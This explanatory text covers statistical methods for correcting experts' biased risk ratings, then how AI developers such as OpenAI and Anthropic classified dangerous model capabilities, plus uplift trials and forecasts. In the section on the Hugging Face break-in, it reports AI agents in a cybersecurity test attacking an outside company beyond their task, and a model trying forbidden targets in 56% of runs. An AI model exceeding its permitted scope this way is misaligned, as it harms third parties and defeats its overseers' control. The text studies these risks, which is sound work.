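Suppose an engineer gave 400 components a 10% chance of failing, and 10 of them failed. Her rating of 10% has log-odds of −2.20, and the observed frequency of 2.5% has log-odds of −3.66, so her ratings need a shift of about −1.47. If she now rates another component at 30%, its log-odds are −0.85. Adding the shift gives −2.31, which is a probability of about 9%.

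Dividing all her ratings by four would give similar results for small risks, but it would turn a rating of 99% into 25%. The log-odds shift turns it into 96%, which makes more sense for a component she is almost sure will fail.

When the past ratings differ, the analyst chooses the shift that makes the corrected ratings add up to the number of events. Ratings of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so no shift can move them. An analyst would have to replace the Explorer panel's 0% for one planned repair with something like 1% before correcting it.

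### The same proportion from fewer ratings

Suppose the engineer had rated only 40 components at 10%, and one failed. The proportion is still 2.5%, so the formula gives the same shift of −1.47, but the data don't justify it. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.1% to 13%, which includes her 10%. If 10% were right, she would see one failure or none about 8% of the time.

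With 400 ratings and 10 failures, the interval for the failure rate is about 1.2% to 4.5%, so she almost certainly rated the components too high. The size of the correction is still uncertain. Her new rating of 30% could become anything from about 4.5% to 15.5%, depending on where the true failure rate lies in that interval.

### Adding a slope

A constant shift lowers every rating or raises every rating. It can't help with a rater who puts safe components too low and dangerous ones too high. The *linear log-odds function* adds a second number, a slope:

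corrected log-odds = a × (stated log-odds) + b

Here b is the shift and a is the slope. If a is 1, the function only shifts the ratings. If a is between 0 and 1, it also pulls them closer together, which corrects overconfidence. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a rating of 80% falls to 42% and a rating of 50% falls to 27%, but a rating of 2% rises to 5%. Ratings near 12% don't change.

The analyst finds a and b by logistic regression, which picks the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. The regression needs past ratings that vary. If the engineer rated everything at 10%, the analyst can't estimate the slope from her record.

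In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested the function on people who estimated the chance that a white blood cell in an image was a blast cell, a possible sign of leukaemia. In the first experiment, 360 online workers with minimal training each judged 120 images. The researchers used 20 of each person's answers to fit a correction for that person, then applied it to the rest.

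Before the correction, the workers were badly overconfident. When they gave a 0% chance of a blast cell, about 28% of the images showed one, and when they gave 100%, only 68% did. The correction brought their probabilities much closer to the observed frequencies. It hardly changed how often individuals were on the right side of 50% (65.3% before and 65.4% after), since moving an answer from 95% to 70% doesn't change the diagnosis. But when the researchers averaged everyone's answers for each image, the correction raised the accuracy of the average from 81.6% to 85.1%, because people who were confidently wrong had less influence.

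The second experiment used a medical labelling app. Most of the users with known occupations were healthcare students or professionals, and they tended to rate the chance of a blast cell too high. Correcting their ratings raised the accuracy of the average from 88.3% to 96.7%. Epping and colleagues suggest that people in medicine lean towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. No patient depended on these answers, so if that is the reason, the habit persists when nobody is accountable. However, the app's users were also competing for prizes, unlike the online workers.

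Most of the gain in the first experiment came from six answers per person, but six outcomes may not be enough to correct an engineer's risk ratings. A correction based on very few answers often moved a person's ratings to about 50%, which removed a poor rater from the average without making that person's own probabilities informative. In addition, about half of the images showed blast cells, so six answers included three of each kind, whereas six ratings of a rare failure would usually include no failures.

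### Correcting a range

Experts often give a range as well as a best estimate, and both can be wrong. Clemen and Lichtendahl start with an expert's 5th percentile L, median R and 95th percentile U for each quantity. Their model multiplies the median by a location factor m, and the distances from the median to the two ends by width factors v and w:

corrected median = mR
corrected low end = mR − v(R − L)
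corrected high end = mR + w(U − R)

An m below 1 means the expert's medians are too high, and a v or w above 1 means the range is too narrow. The model uses Bayes' theorem to estimate how plausible each combination of factors is from quantities whose true values are known. It then averages the corrected forecasts over those combinations.

They tested the model on an expert who had estimated how many radar-tracked objects entered orbit in each of 26 years. The true number fell outside his 90% range 18 times, when two or three times would have been normal. The model's middle estimate of m was 0.41, so his medians seemed to be about two and a half times too high. For the following year he gave a median of 712 and a range of 572 to 865, which the model corrected to a median of 335 and a range of 2 to 1,490.

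The evidence that his ranges were too narrow is overwhelming, but the evidence that his medians were too high is much weaker. The true number was below his median in 17 of the 26 years and above it in nine. If his medians were unbiased and the years independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 17% of the time. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, argue that three percentiles aren't enough to estimate both kinds of bias, so they correct only the width when experts give three. They correct the median when experts give five. Clemen and Lichtendahl don't report how many objects entered orbit in the following year, so we can't tell whether 335 was better than 712.

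Cooke's weights give little influence to an expert whose errors all run in the same direction. If her errors are consistent, correcting her ratings instead lets the analyst keep the information in them.

### Borrowing evidence from other raters

The engineer with 40 ratings and one failure has too short a record to base a correction on alone, but her colleagues' records may help. In a *hierarchical* model, the analyst assumes that raters in a group have different biases that cluster around a group average. The group's records provide a *prior*, which is the range of corrections that seem plausible for her before the analyst looks at her own record. The fewer outcomes her record contains, the more closely her correction follows the prior.

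Suppose the log-odds shifts of other engineers at the plant follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. After 400 ratings of 10% and 10 failures, the most probable shift for this engineer is about −1.09, which corrects a rating of 30% to 13%. After 40 ratings of 10% and one failure, it is only about −0.43, which corrects 30% to 22%. A simple calculation from the engineer's failure rate alone would give a shift of −1.47 in both cases, even though the second includes only one failure.

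The prior can also strengthen a correction. If her colleagues' shifts average −0.7, meaning their stated odds are about twice what they should be, her most probable shift after 40 ratings is about −0.89, and a 30% rating becomes 15%. Most of that correction comes from her colleagues' mistakes, so if she is the one careful rater in a group that exaggerates, the model will wrongly lower her ratings until her record is long enough to show that she is different.

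An analyst with no data on other raters can still centre the prior on no correction. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this when correcting the scores of an AI model that grades in place of people. Its prior is centred on a shift of zero and a slope of one, and the data can then change these estimates.

Clemen and Lichtendahl's hierarchical model used seven space-debris experts to correct the estimate of a hypothetical eighth who had no record. His median fell only from 450 to 417, but his range widened from 400–500 to 38–1,202. The correction assumes that he resembles the other seven. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) makes a similar assumption about future forecasters, and notes that estimating each person's bias is very difficult when most people give only one forecast per problem.

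Hierarchical models don't always improve much on simpler ones. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014) added a hierarchy to a linear log-odds correction. The hierarchical version did slightly better on the average Brier score but slightly worse on individual problems. The case for a hierarchy is strongest when each rater has a short record.

### The aerospace method

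Ferregut and colleagues, who claimed that aerospace experts overestimate failure rates, proposed a correction that also combines evidence from many components. It works as follows:

1. For each component, divide the observed failure rate by the expert's estimate. A ratio of 0.25 means that the expert's figure was four times too high.
2. Calculate the average of these ratios and how much they vary.
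3. Move each ratio towards the average. Components with few failures move further, because their own data say less.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the ratios stop changing, then multiply each expert estimate by its final ratio.

The idea is sensible, but the equations have a flaw. They fit the ratios and the variation between them to the data, and the fit improves without limit as the variation shrinks to zero. The procedure can therefore give every component exactly the same ratio. For example, suppose two components have five failures each, and their observed rates are 20% and 60% of the expert's estimates. After five rounds, the method puts both ratios at about 33% with almost no uncertainty, which is more certainty than five failures each can support. A prior that keeps the variation above zero would prevent this.

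The method also can't use a component that has never failed, because it needs at least one observed time between failures. Those components may have the most exaggerated ratings, so leaving them out will tend to make the correction too small.

### Whether a past bias predicts the next one

All of these methods assume that the rater will keep making the same kind of error. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, tested this assumption on forecasts of inflation, economic growth and unemployment from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They estimated a correction with a slope and no shift from one round of forecasts and applied it to the next.

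The table shows average scores on a version of the Brier score for several ordered outcomes, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Inflation, before → after | Growth, before → after | Unemployment, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
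| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

The correction helped with all three current-year forecasts but made eight of the nine longer-range ones worse. An analyst must wait five years to learn how wrong a five-year forecast was, and by then the economy and the forecasters may have changed. The same problem arises when an engineer rates the risk over a plant's twenty-year life. Before using a correction, the analyst should estimate it from the older half of the record and check that it improves the ratings in the newer half.

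A bias may also differ between common and rare events. Suppose a doctor reads symptoms correctly but always assumes that half her patients have the disease. The correction to her ratings, in log-odds, is −2.2 in a clinic where 10% of patients have it and −4.6 in one where 1% do. An analyst who applies the first clinic's correction in the second will change a rating of 50% to 10%, when the patient's actual chance of having the disease is 1%.

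The error can even change direction. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) used six fisheries experts' estimates of how much of a fish stock remained compared with its unfished size. The experts tended to overestimate badly depleted stocks and underestimate healthy ones, so shifting every estimate by the same amount would have made one group worse. Perälä and colleagues let the bias vary with the true value, and their corrected estimates were better than the uncorrected ones. But their method needs past cases from the whole range, and there are none for a harm that nobody has yet seen. Any correction for such a harm assumes that the rater treats rare harms like common ones.

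### What raters do when they expect a correction

Raters who know their ratings will be corrected may change them to cancel the correction. The statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1971 that you and an expert may be on "the escalator to perdition" if the expert suspects you of tempering his judgements.

Suppose an engineer rates the risk that valves will stick, which they do in 4% of years. She wants the plant to plan for 8%, so she writes 8%. The analyst sees that her ratings are twice the observed rate and starts halving them. When she finds out, she doubles her next rating to 16%. The analyst sees that this is four times the observed rate and divides by four.

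| The analyst divides by | She writes | The plant uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2, without her knowledge | 8% | 4% |
| 2 | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 32% | 8% |
| 8 | 64% | 8% |
| 16 | 100% | 6.25% |

In the last row, she would need to write 128% to get her way. Ratings stop at 100%, so she has to give that rating to every valve with a true risk above about 3%, and her ratings no longer show which of those valves to replace first. An honest engineer could start the same process. If she believes the risk is 4% but hears that the analyst halves everybody's ratings, she may write 8% so that the plant uses 4%. Anyone who reads her original figure will then think the valve is twice as dangerous as she does.

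It is unclear how often this happens. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit that they have no strong counterargument to Savage, but believe that most experts would prefer to be calibrated. They cite no experiment on the question. Hartley and French worry that altering experts' figures may make the experts less accountable for them. An engineer who knows that someone else will adjust her rating may take less care over it.

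Neither problem affects old ratings from people who never expected a correction. For new ratings, the analyst can tell the engineer about the correction, show her the record behind it and let her give a separate figure that she wants the plant to plan for. The analyst should estimate the correction only from ratings the engineer gave before she knew about it. If her ratings jump soon after she learns of it and nothing about the valves has changed, the old correction no longer applies.

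### When to leave a high rating alone

An analyst should usually leave a high rating unchanged if there is no record of similar ratings. In *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) point out that past estimates can't be used to correct an expert without such data. In their example, a company wants to know whether its new security system will fail. A breach would provide only one outcome, and the company would probably change the system afterwards, so that outcome might be little help in correcting the next rating.

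A long record can also be misleading, for example if the owner repaired the components with the highest ratings. And if the engineer has a specific new reason for concern, her routine ratings may be a poor guide to how much to correct the new one. Suppose she has rated hundreds of components at 10% and now rates one at 60% because she has found a crack in it. The shift of −1.47 would lower that to 26%, but nothing in her record shows that she exaggerates the danger of cracks.

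Sometimes correcting a rating doesn't change the decision. If an inspection is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 2%, the plant should inspect the component whether its risk is 30% or 9%. The analyst can note that the rating may be too high without arguing about how much too high it is.

### Recording the correction

Whoever corrects a rating should keep the original and record each change separately. An entry for the component rated at 30% might look like this:

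| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw rating | 30% chance of failure within one year of normal use |
| What the engineer meant | Best estimate, with no margin |
| Correction | Log-odds shift of −1.47, from 400 earlier best estimates and 10 failures |
| Corrected estimate | 9%, or 4.5% to 15.5% allowing for uncertainty in the shift |
| Planning figure | 15%, chosen by the plant manager because a failure could injure someone |

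If the entry contained only the 15%, a later analyst who had heard that this engineer exaggerates might apply the shift again and get about 4%. With the full entry, the analyst can see that somebody has already corrected the rating and that the difference between 9% and 15% is a deliberate margin. If more failures later show that the shift was too large, the analyst can recalculate from the 30%.

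The second row matters when an engineer has already separated her estimate from her margin. If she wrote "best estimate 2%; use 5% for planning", a shift learned from her best estimates applies only to the 2%, because applying it to the 5% would treat her declared margin as a mistake.

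## How AI developers and specialists have rated model danger

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is accountable for the models it rates. When it rates how dangerous a model could be, it usually publishes a category rather than a best estimate and a separate planning figure, both of which readers could check. It has also put models in a more dangerous category because it could not show that they belonged in the lower one, a practice known as *precautionary classification*.

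Outside specialists, such as virologists and skilled forecasters, have given probabilities, and researchers have compared some of them with results. These specialists aren't accountable for any model, so their errors show how wrong a rating can be when the rater isn't accountable for the system.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI publishes a *system card* for each major model, which describes the company's tests and its view of the risks. OpenAI's internal rules, called the Preparedness Framework, define "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A model counts as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

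In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, though it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High. It reasoned that earlier models had come close to the threshold and each new one was slightly better. A company that waits for clear evidence from a single release may cross the threshold without noticing if each improvement looks too small to matter.

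The test results were mixed. The model scored higher than any previous OpenAI model on questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, but below the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that it correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions, while an earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison favoured the newer model.

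OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model without its usual refusals. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts were nearly independent raters of the same model, although OpenAI chose them. They seem less worried about novices than the High category implies, but neither they nor OpenAI gave a probability, so nobody can measure the difference.

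OpenAI's "High" category describes what a model could do without safeguards. OpenAI may release the model after adding safeguards, so the rating doesn't mean that harm is likely. Reading it that way is the same mistake as assuming that "high" on a plant's form means a risk of one in ten.

Anthropic made a similar decision two months earlier. It released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that they were necessary. It said it had not determined whether the model needed them.

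Precautions like these can last a long time, because removing one requires evidence that a capability is absent. OpenAI reused its wording about ChatGPT agent almost unchanged for gpt-5-thinking, its next major model. In February 2026 it still treated its newest model as High in biology, although that model also scored below the median expert on the questions about laboratory procedures.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

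In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it could not be certain the model had these abilities but "cannot rule out the possibility".

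OpenAI uses three tests when deciding whether to rate a model High: hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing them necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, since none includes a defended target. It therefore accepts that a rule treating every model that passes as High will include some that don't have the capability.

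GPT-5.3-Codex did little or no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on two of the tests. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High because it wasn't consistent enough. On the web-application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, it scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. Each model made three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be due to chance. The two models did equally well on the puzzles. The change of category must therefore reflect either a small improvement that crossed a fixed threshold or a larger improvement on the simulated network.

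When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology, it adds one explicit margin by counting refusals as correct answers, so that they don't hide what the model can do. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 30 scores 90%. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to about 8% of the questions on one biology test, so the margin there was small. OpenAI publishes these rates, so readers can see how much the margin could have added.

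A short announcement can leave out that a risk rating was precautionary. On the day GPT-5.3-Codex was released, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post reported by Fortune (2026). In the system card, OpenAI had said only that it was treating the model as High. Someone who read only Altman's post would have thought OpenAI had established that the model reached that level, when it had applied the rating as a precaution.

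### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, it described preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold.

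Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

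These results are much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for its earlier precautions. They still leave room for judgement, because the first definition of Critical requires attacks on "many" systems and the published examples involve only a few. OpenAI's full investigation may have covered more.

| Date | Model and field | OpenAI's rating | Certainty expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, biology | Treated as High | No definitive evidence |
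| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, cyber | Below High | Expected models to reach High soon |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | Treated as High | Could not rule it out |
| August 2026 | Astra, cyber | Possibly Critical | Could not rule it out |
| September 2026 | Astra, cyber | Critical | Believed the model met the definition |

None of these ratings includes a probability. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, so a few false alarms wouldn't by themselves show that OpenAI had overestimated the danger.

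Later ratings give some indication of whether the warnings were excessive. When OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, it predicted that models would reach High "in the near future", and less than three months later it had a model that passed all its tests. Its August warning about Astra became a firm rating in 25 days. In both cases, OpenAI itself judged whether its warning had come true. The Astra warning was delaying a release, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to withdraw it, but OpenAI also had a reputational reason to keep it.

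### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. OpenAI had rated all its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High in cybersecurity.

The break-in makes it harder to argue that the High rating was an exaggeration. The definition of High includes automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the agents had successfully attacked a real company. If Hugging Face's defences were strong, the agents may have come close to meeting the second definition of Critical. But one successful attack doesn't show how often such attacks would work.

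OpenAI's categories also left out much of what went wrong. They describe what a model can do when somebody directs it, but here the agents attacked an outsider when they were supposed to be solving a test. OpenAI later built a test for this behaviour from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. None of the ratings in the table included a probability that an agent would do this, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 56%.

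The distinction between High and Critical also mattered in practice, because a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but the agents were running in an internal test. The company had presumably judged that test safe enough to run. If so, the people accountable for the system underestimated its risk, and their error came to light because something went wrong, as NASA's did with Challenger.

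### A laboratory trial with novices

OpenAI's definition of High in biology is about what novices could achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

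Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The three main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus widely used in research. Four of the participants with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of those without them (6.6%).

Hong and colleagues aimed to measure *uplift*, the increase in a person's success at a harmful task from using an AI model. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers then combined results from all the tasks and estimated that the models would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

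The trial was too small for such low success rates, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. More detailed measures suggest the models did help. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

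Other evidence shows a much larger effect when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets where the two could be compared. A developer that relied on such questions would reasonably worry about novices, although answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

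The laboratory trial can't show that OpenAI was wrong to treat its models as High, because participants didn't use ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. The trial is a better check on Anthropic's precaution, because participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the start. It gives no sign that the model made novices dramatically more successful. But participants could switch between models from three companies, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one model.

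The trial also does not show what newer models can do. In a commentary published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the trial notes that companies launched four new leading models while it was under way. He also suggests that the trial may understate what the models could do in practice, since 40% of participants with access to them never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. Better tools and more practice could help.

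The trial also didn't test whether AI helps teams of trained scientists, whom developers have to worry about too. That was closer to what worried the seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent. On the other hand, the researchers made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying some of the tasks.

### What outsiders expected from the trial

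Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 outsiders to forecast them: 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares their median forecasts with the outcome. The ratios in the table are calculated from the two columns before them.

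| | Success with internet only | Success with language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |

The overall forecast of 12% for people without language models could have been right. At that success rate, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. The 27% forecast for people with the models was clearly too high. At that rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people is about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it is only about 0.3%.

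The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the result, but they expected the smallest relative benefit from AI. Their main mistake was to greatly overestimate how easy novices would find the laboratory work, with or without AI. Someone who saw only their 40% forecast for novices with AI might conclude that they were exaggerating what AI could do. Also asking for the success rate without AI, like asking for a base rate in a good elicitation, shows where most of the error was.

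The differences between the groups are uncertain. The virologists' median forecast for people with language models was twice that of everyone else, but chance could produce a gap that large about 6.5% of the time. The forecasts were also compared with only one trial, so a single unexpected result could have made all the forecasters wrong together.

None of these people would have been accountable for a model that turned out to be dangerous. The researchers who planned the trial weren't accountable for the models either, and they also expected far too much success. The outsiders forecast 27% without a developer's reason to fear missing a danger, so the same forecast from a developer would not by itself show that fear had raised it.

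### Specialists on catastrophes

Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among specialists in AI risk and 0.38% among superforecasters. Nobody can check those forecasts yet, so it isn't known which group is wrong.

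A more recent survey produced much higher figures, partly because it covered less extreme events. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists between September and November 2025. They used the *Delphi method*, in which specialists answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The specialists estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

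Assuming governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10%. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical and affordable precautions, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

The ratings add up to at least 1.8 expected catastrophes from those 18 risks by September 2030. This sum is valid even if the risks are connected, although one disaster could count under several headings. If none of the risks has led to a catastrophe by then, that will suggest the ratings were too high, but it won't prove it. If the ratings were right and the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe could still be as high as 15%, and it would be higher if catastrophes tended to occur together.

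The definition of catastrophe may explain some of the high numbers. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. If an expert added up losses over five years, damage of $20 billion a year would be enough for a catastrophe. The 2022 tournament asked about AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

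The choice of experts may also have raised the ratings. Of the 826 people invited through the two routes the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts may have been unusually concerned and had no record of accurate forecasts. The researchers also report averages, which a few very high answers can raise.

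### Too much harm and too little progress

The same specialists who may overestimate catastrophes have often underestimated how fast AI improves. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems did so in July 2025. This was one event, and events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen, but Parry and colleagues also note that scores on AI tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

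An expert can rate progress too low and still rate harm too high. For a model to cause a disaster, it has to be capable enough, and then somebody has to misuse it, succeed and escape detection. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that models will soon be capable enough, and a 10% chance of a disaster if they are. She will rate the risk of disaster at 3%. If models are in fact certain to become capable enough, but the chance of a disaster is then only 0.5%, she has underestimated progress by a factor of more than three and overestimated the risk of disaster by a factor of six.

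The laboratory trial is a mild example of this. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, yet few completed the three main tasks. Good answers removed one obstacle, but participants still faced others, such as keeping cells alive.

Forecasters seem to see a fairly weak connection between ability and disaster. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which language models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. When 65 of them learned the actual result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

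A record of underestimating AI progress therefore justifies raising someone's estimates of what models will soon be able to do, but it is not enough reason to raise their estimate of harm. After learning that their forecast for the trial had been far too high, the forecasters expected only 7% of people with language models to succeed if researchers repeated it in 2026, which may have been an overcorrection.

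### Whether developers overestimate

No published study yet shows that accountable AI developers overestimate the danger of their models. OpenAI is accountable for its models, but it rated their danger in categories, without probabilities. Forecasters gave probabilities for the laboratory trial and learned the outcome, but Parry and colleagues didn't report results for developers' staff. Saeri and colleagues surveyed people from industry, universities and governments, but combined their answers, and the five-year period those answers cover hasn't ended.

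As a precaution, OpenAI had a stated policy of setting some ratings higher than it could prove. This doesn't show that the company's best estimates were too high. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence of underestimation, though of a danger that the categories didn't measure.

A fair test would be to have developers' staff and outsiders answer the same question before anyone knows the answer. METR's commentary recommends new laboratory trials about twice a year, and each could include this test. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and adding developers' staff to the forecasting survey would cost very little by comparison. The staff would need to give their best estimates anonymously, since a company might not want to be associated with a high estimate. If they repeatedly predicted more uplift than the outsiders did, and more than the trials found, that would be the first direct evidence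 that they overestimate it.

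## Estimating the danger of an AI model step by step

An engineer who overestimates how often valves fail can discover the error from the records of a few hundred valves. An AI developer has no such record for the worst harms. Suppose a company's staff give a model a 1% chance per year of contributing to a disaster, and the company replaces the model after six months. If the rating is right, there is a 99.5% chance that the model contributes to no disaster in that time. By the 3/n rule, showing that 1% was too high would take about 300 years without a disaster, or 600 such models.

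The staff can still check parts of the estimate. For a disaster to happen, someone has to attempt an attack, get useful help from the model and succeed. Researchers can measure some of these steps within months. The staff can also tie each estimate to a model's capabilities rather than its name, so the estimate stays useful after the company replaces the model.

### Splitting an attack into steps

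Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure for doing this, which they developed for cyberattacks:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. Their own categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep those that are common or plausible and in which AI would help.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Split the chance of success into the steps an attacker must complete.
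3. Estimate every factor as it would be without AI. This is the *baseline*.
4. Choose an indicator of what an AI model can do, usually a test whose tasks can be ranked by difficulty.
5. Ask experts what each factor would become if attackers had an AI model that could do every task up to a given level.
6. Draw random values from the experts' ranges, multiply them and repeat, which gives a range for the yearly damage.

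In the fifth step, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain piece of malware if a given coding task is the hardest one its AI model can complete more than nine times out of ten. Because the estimate is tied to a task rather than a particular model, a developer can test its next model and look up the matching estimate.

The baseline helps to locate errors, such as the virologists' overestimate of how often novices would succeed in the laboratory without AI.

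To test whether an expert reviewer was reading the baseline figures critically, Murray and colleagues also falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. A developer could run the same test with little effort. It shows that a reviewer is paying attention, but not that the unaltered figures are right.

Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but splitting too finely causes its own errors. Someone estimating the chance of a network break-in can draw on experience with every method of entry. A list of specific methods will miss some, and two experts rating the same item may picture different attacks.

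The choice of what to include can also make the total too high or too low, whoever supplies the numbers. When the researchers applied the method to cyberattacks, they assumed that attackers could get past an AI model's safeguards and that defenders wouldn't improve their defences. Both assumptions raise the estimate. They also left out many scenarios and didn't model rare, extreme losses separately, which probably lowers it. An analyst who finds a developer's total too high should check for assumptions like these before blaming the staff's judgement.

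### Nine experts on ransomware

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to nine scenarios. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because experts were scarce and the work was demanding, the panel rated only one scenario, in which moderately skilled criminals attack small businesses with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay).

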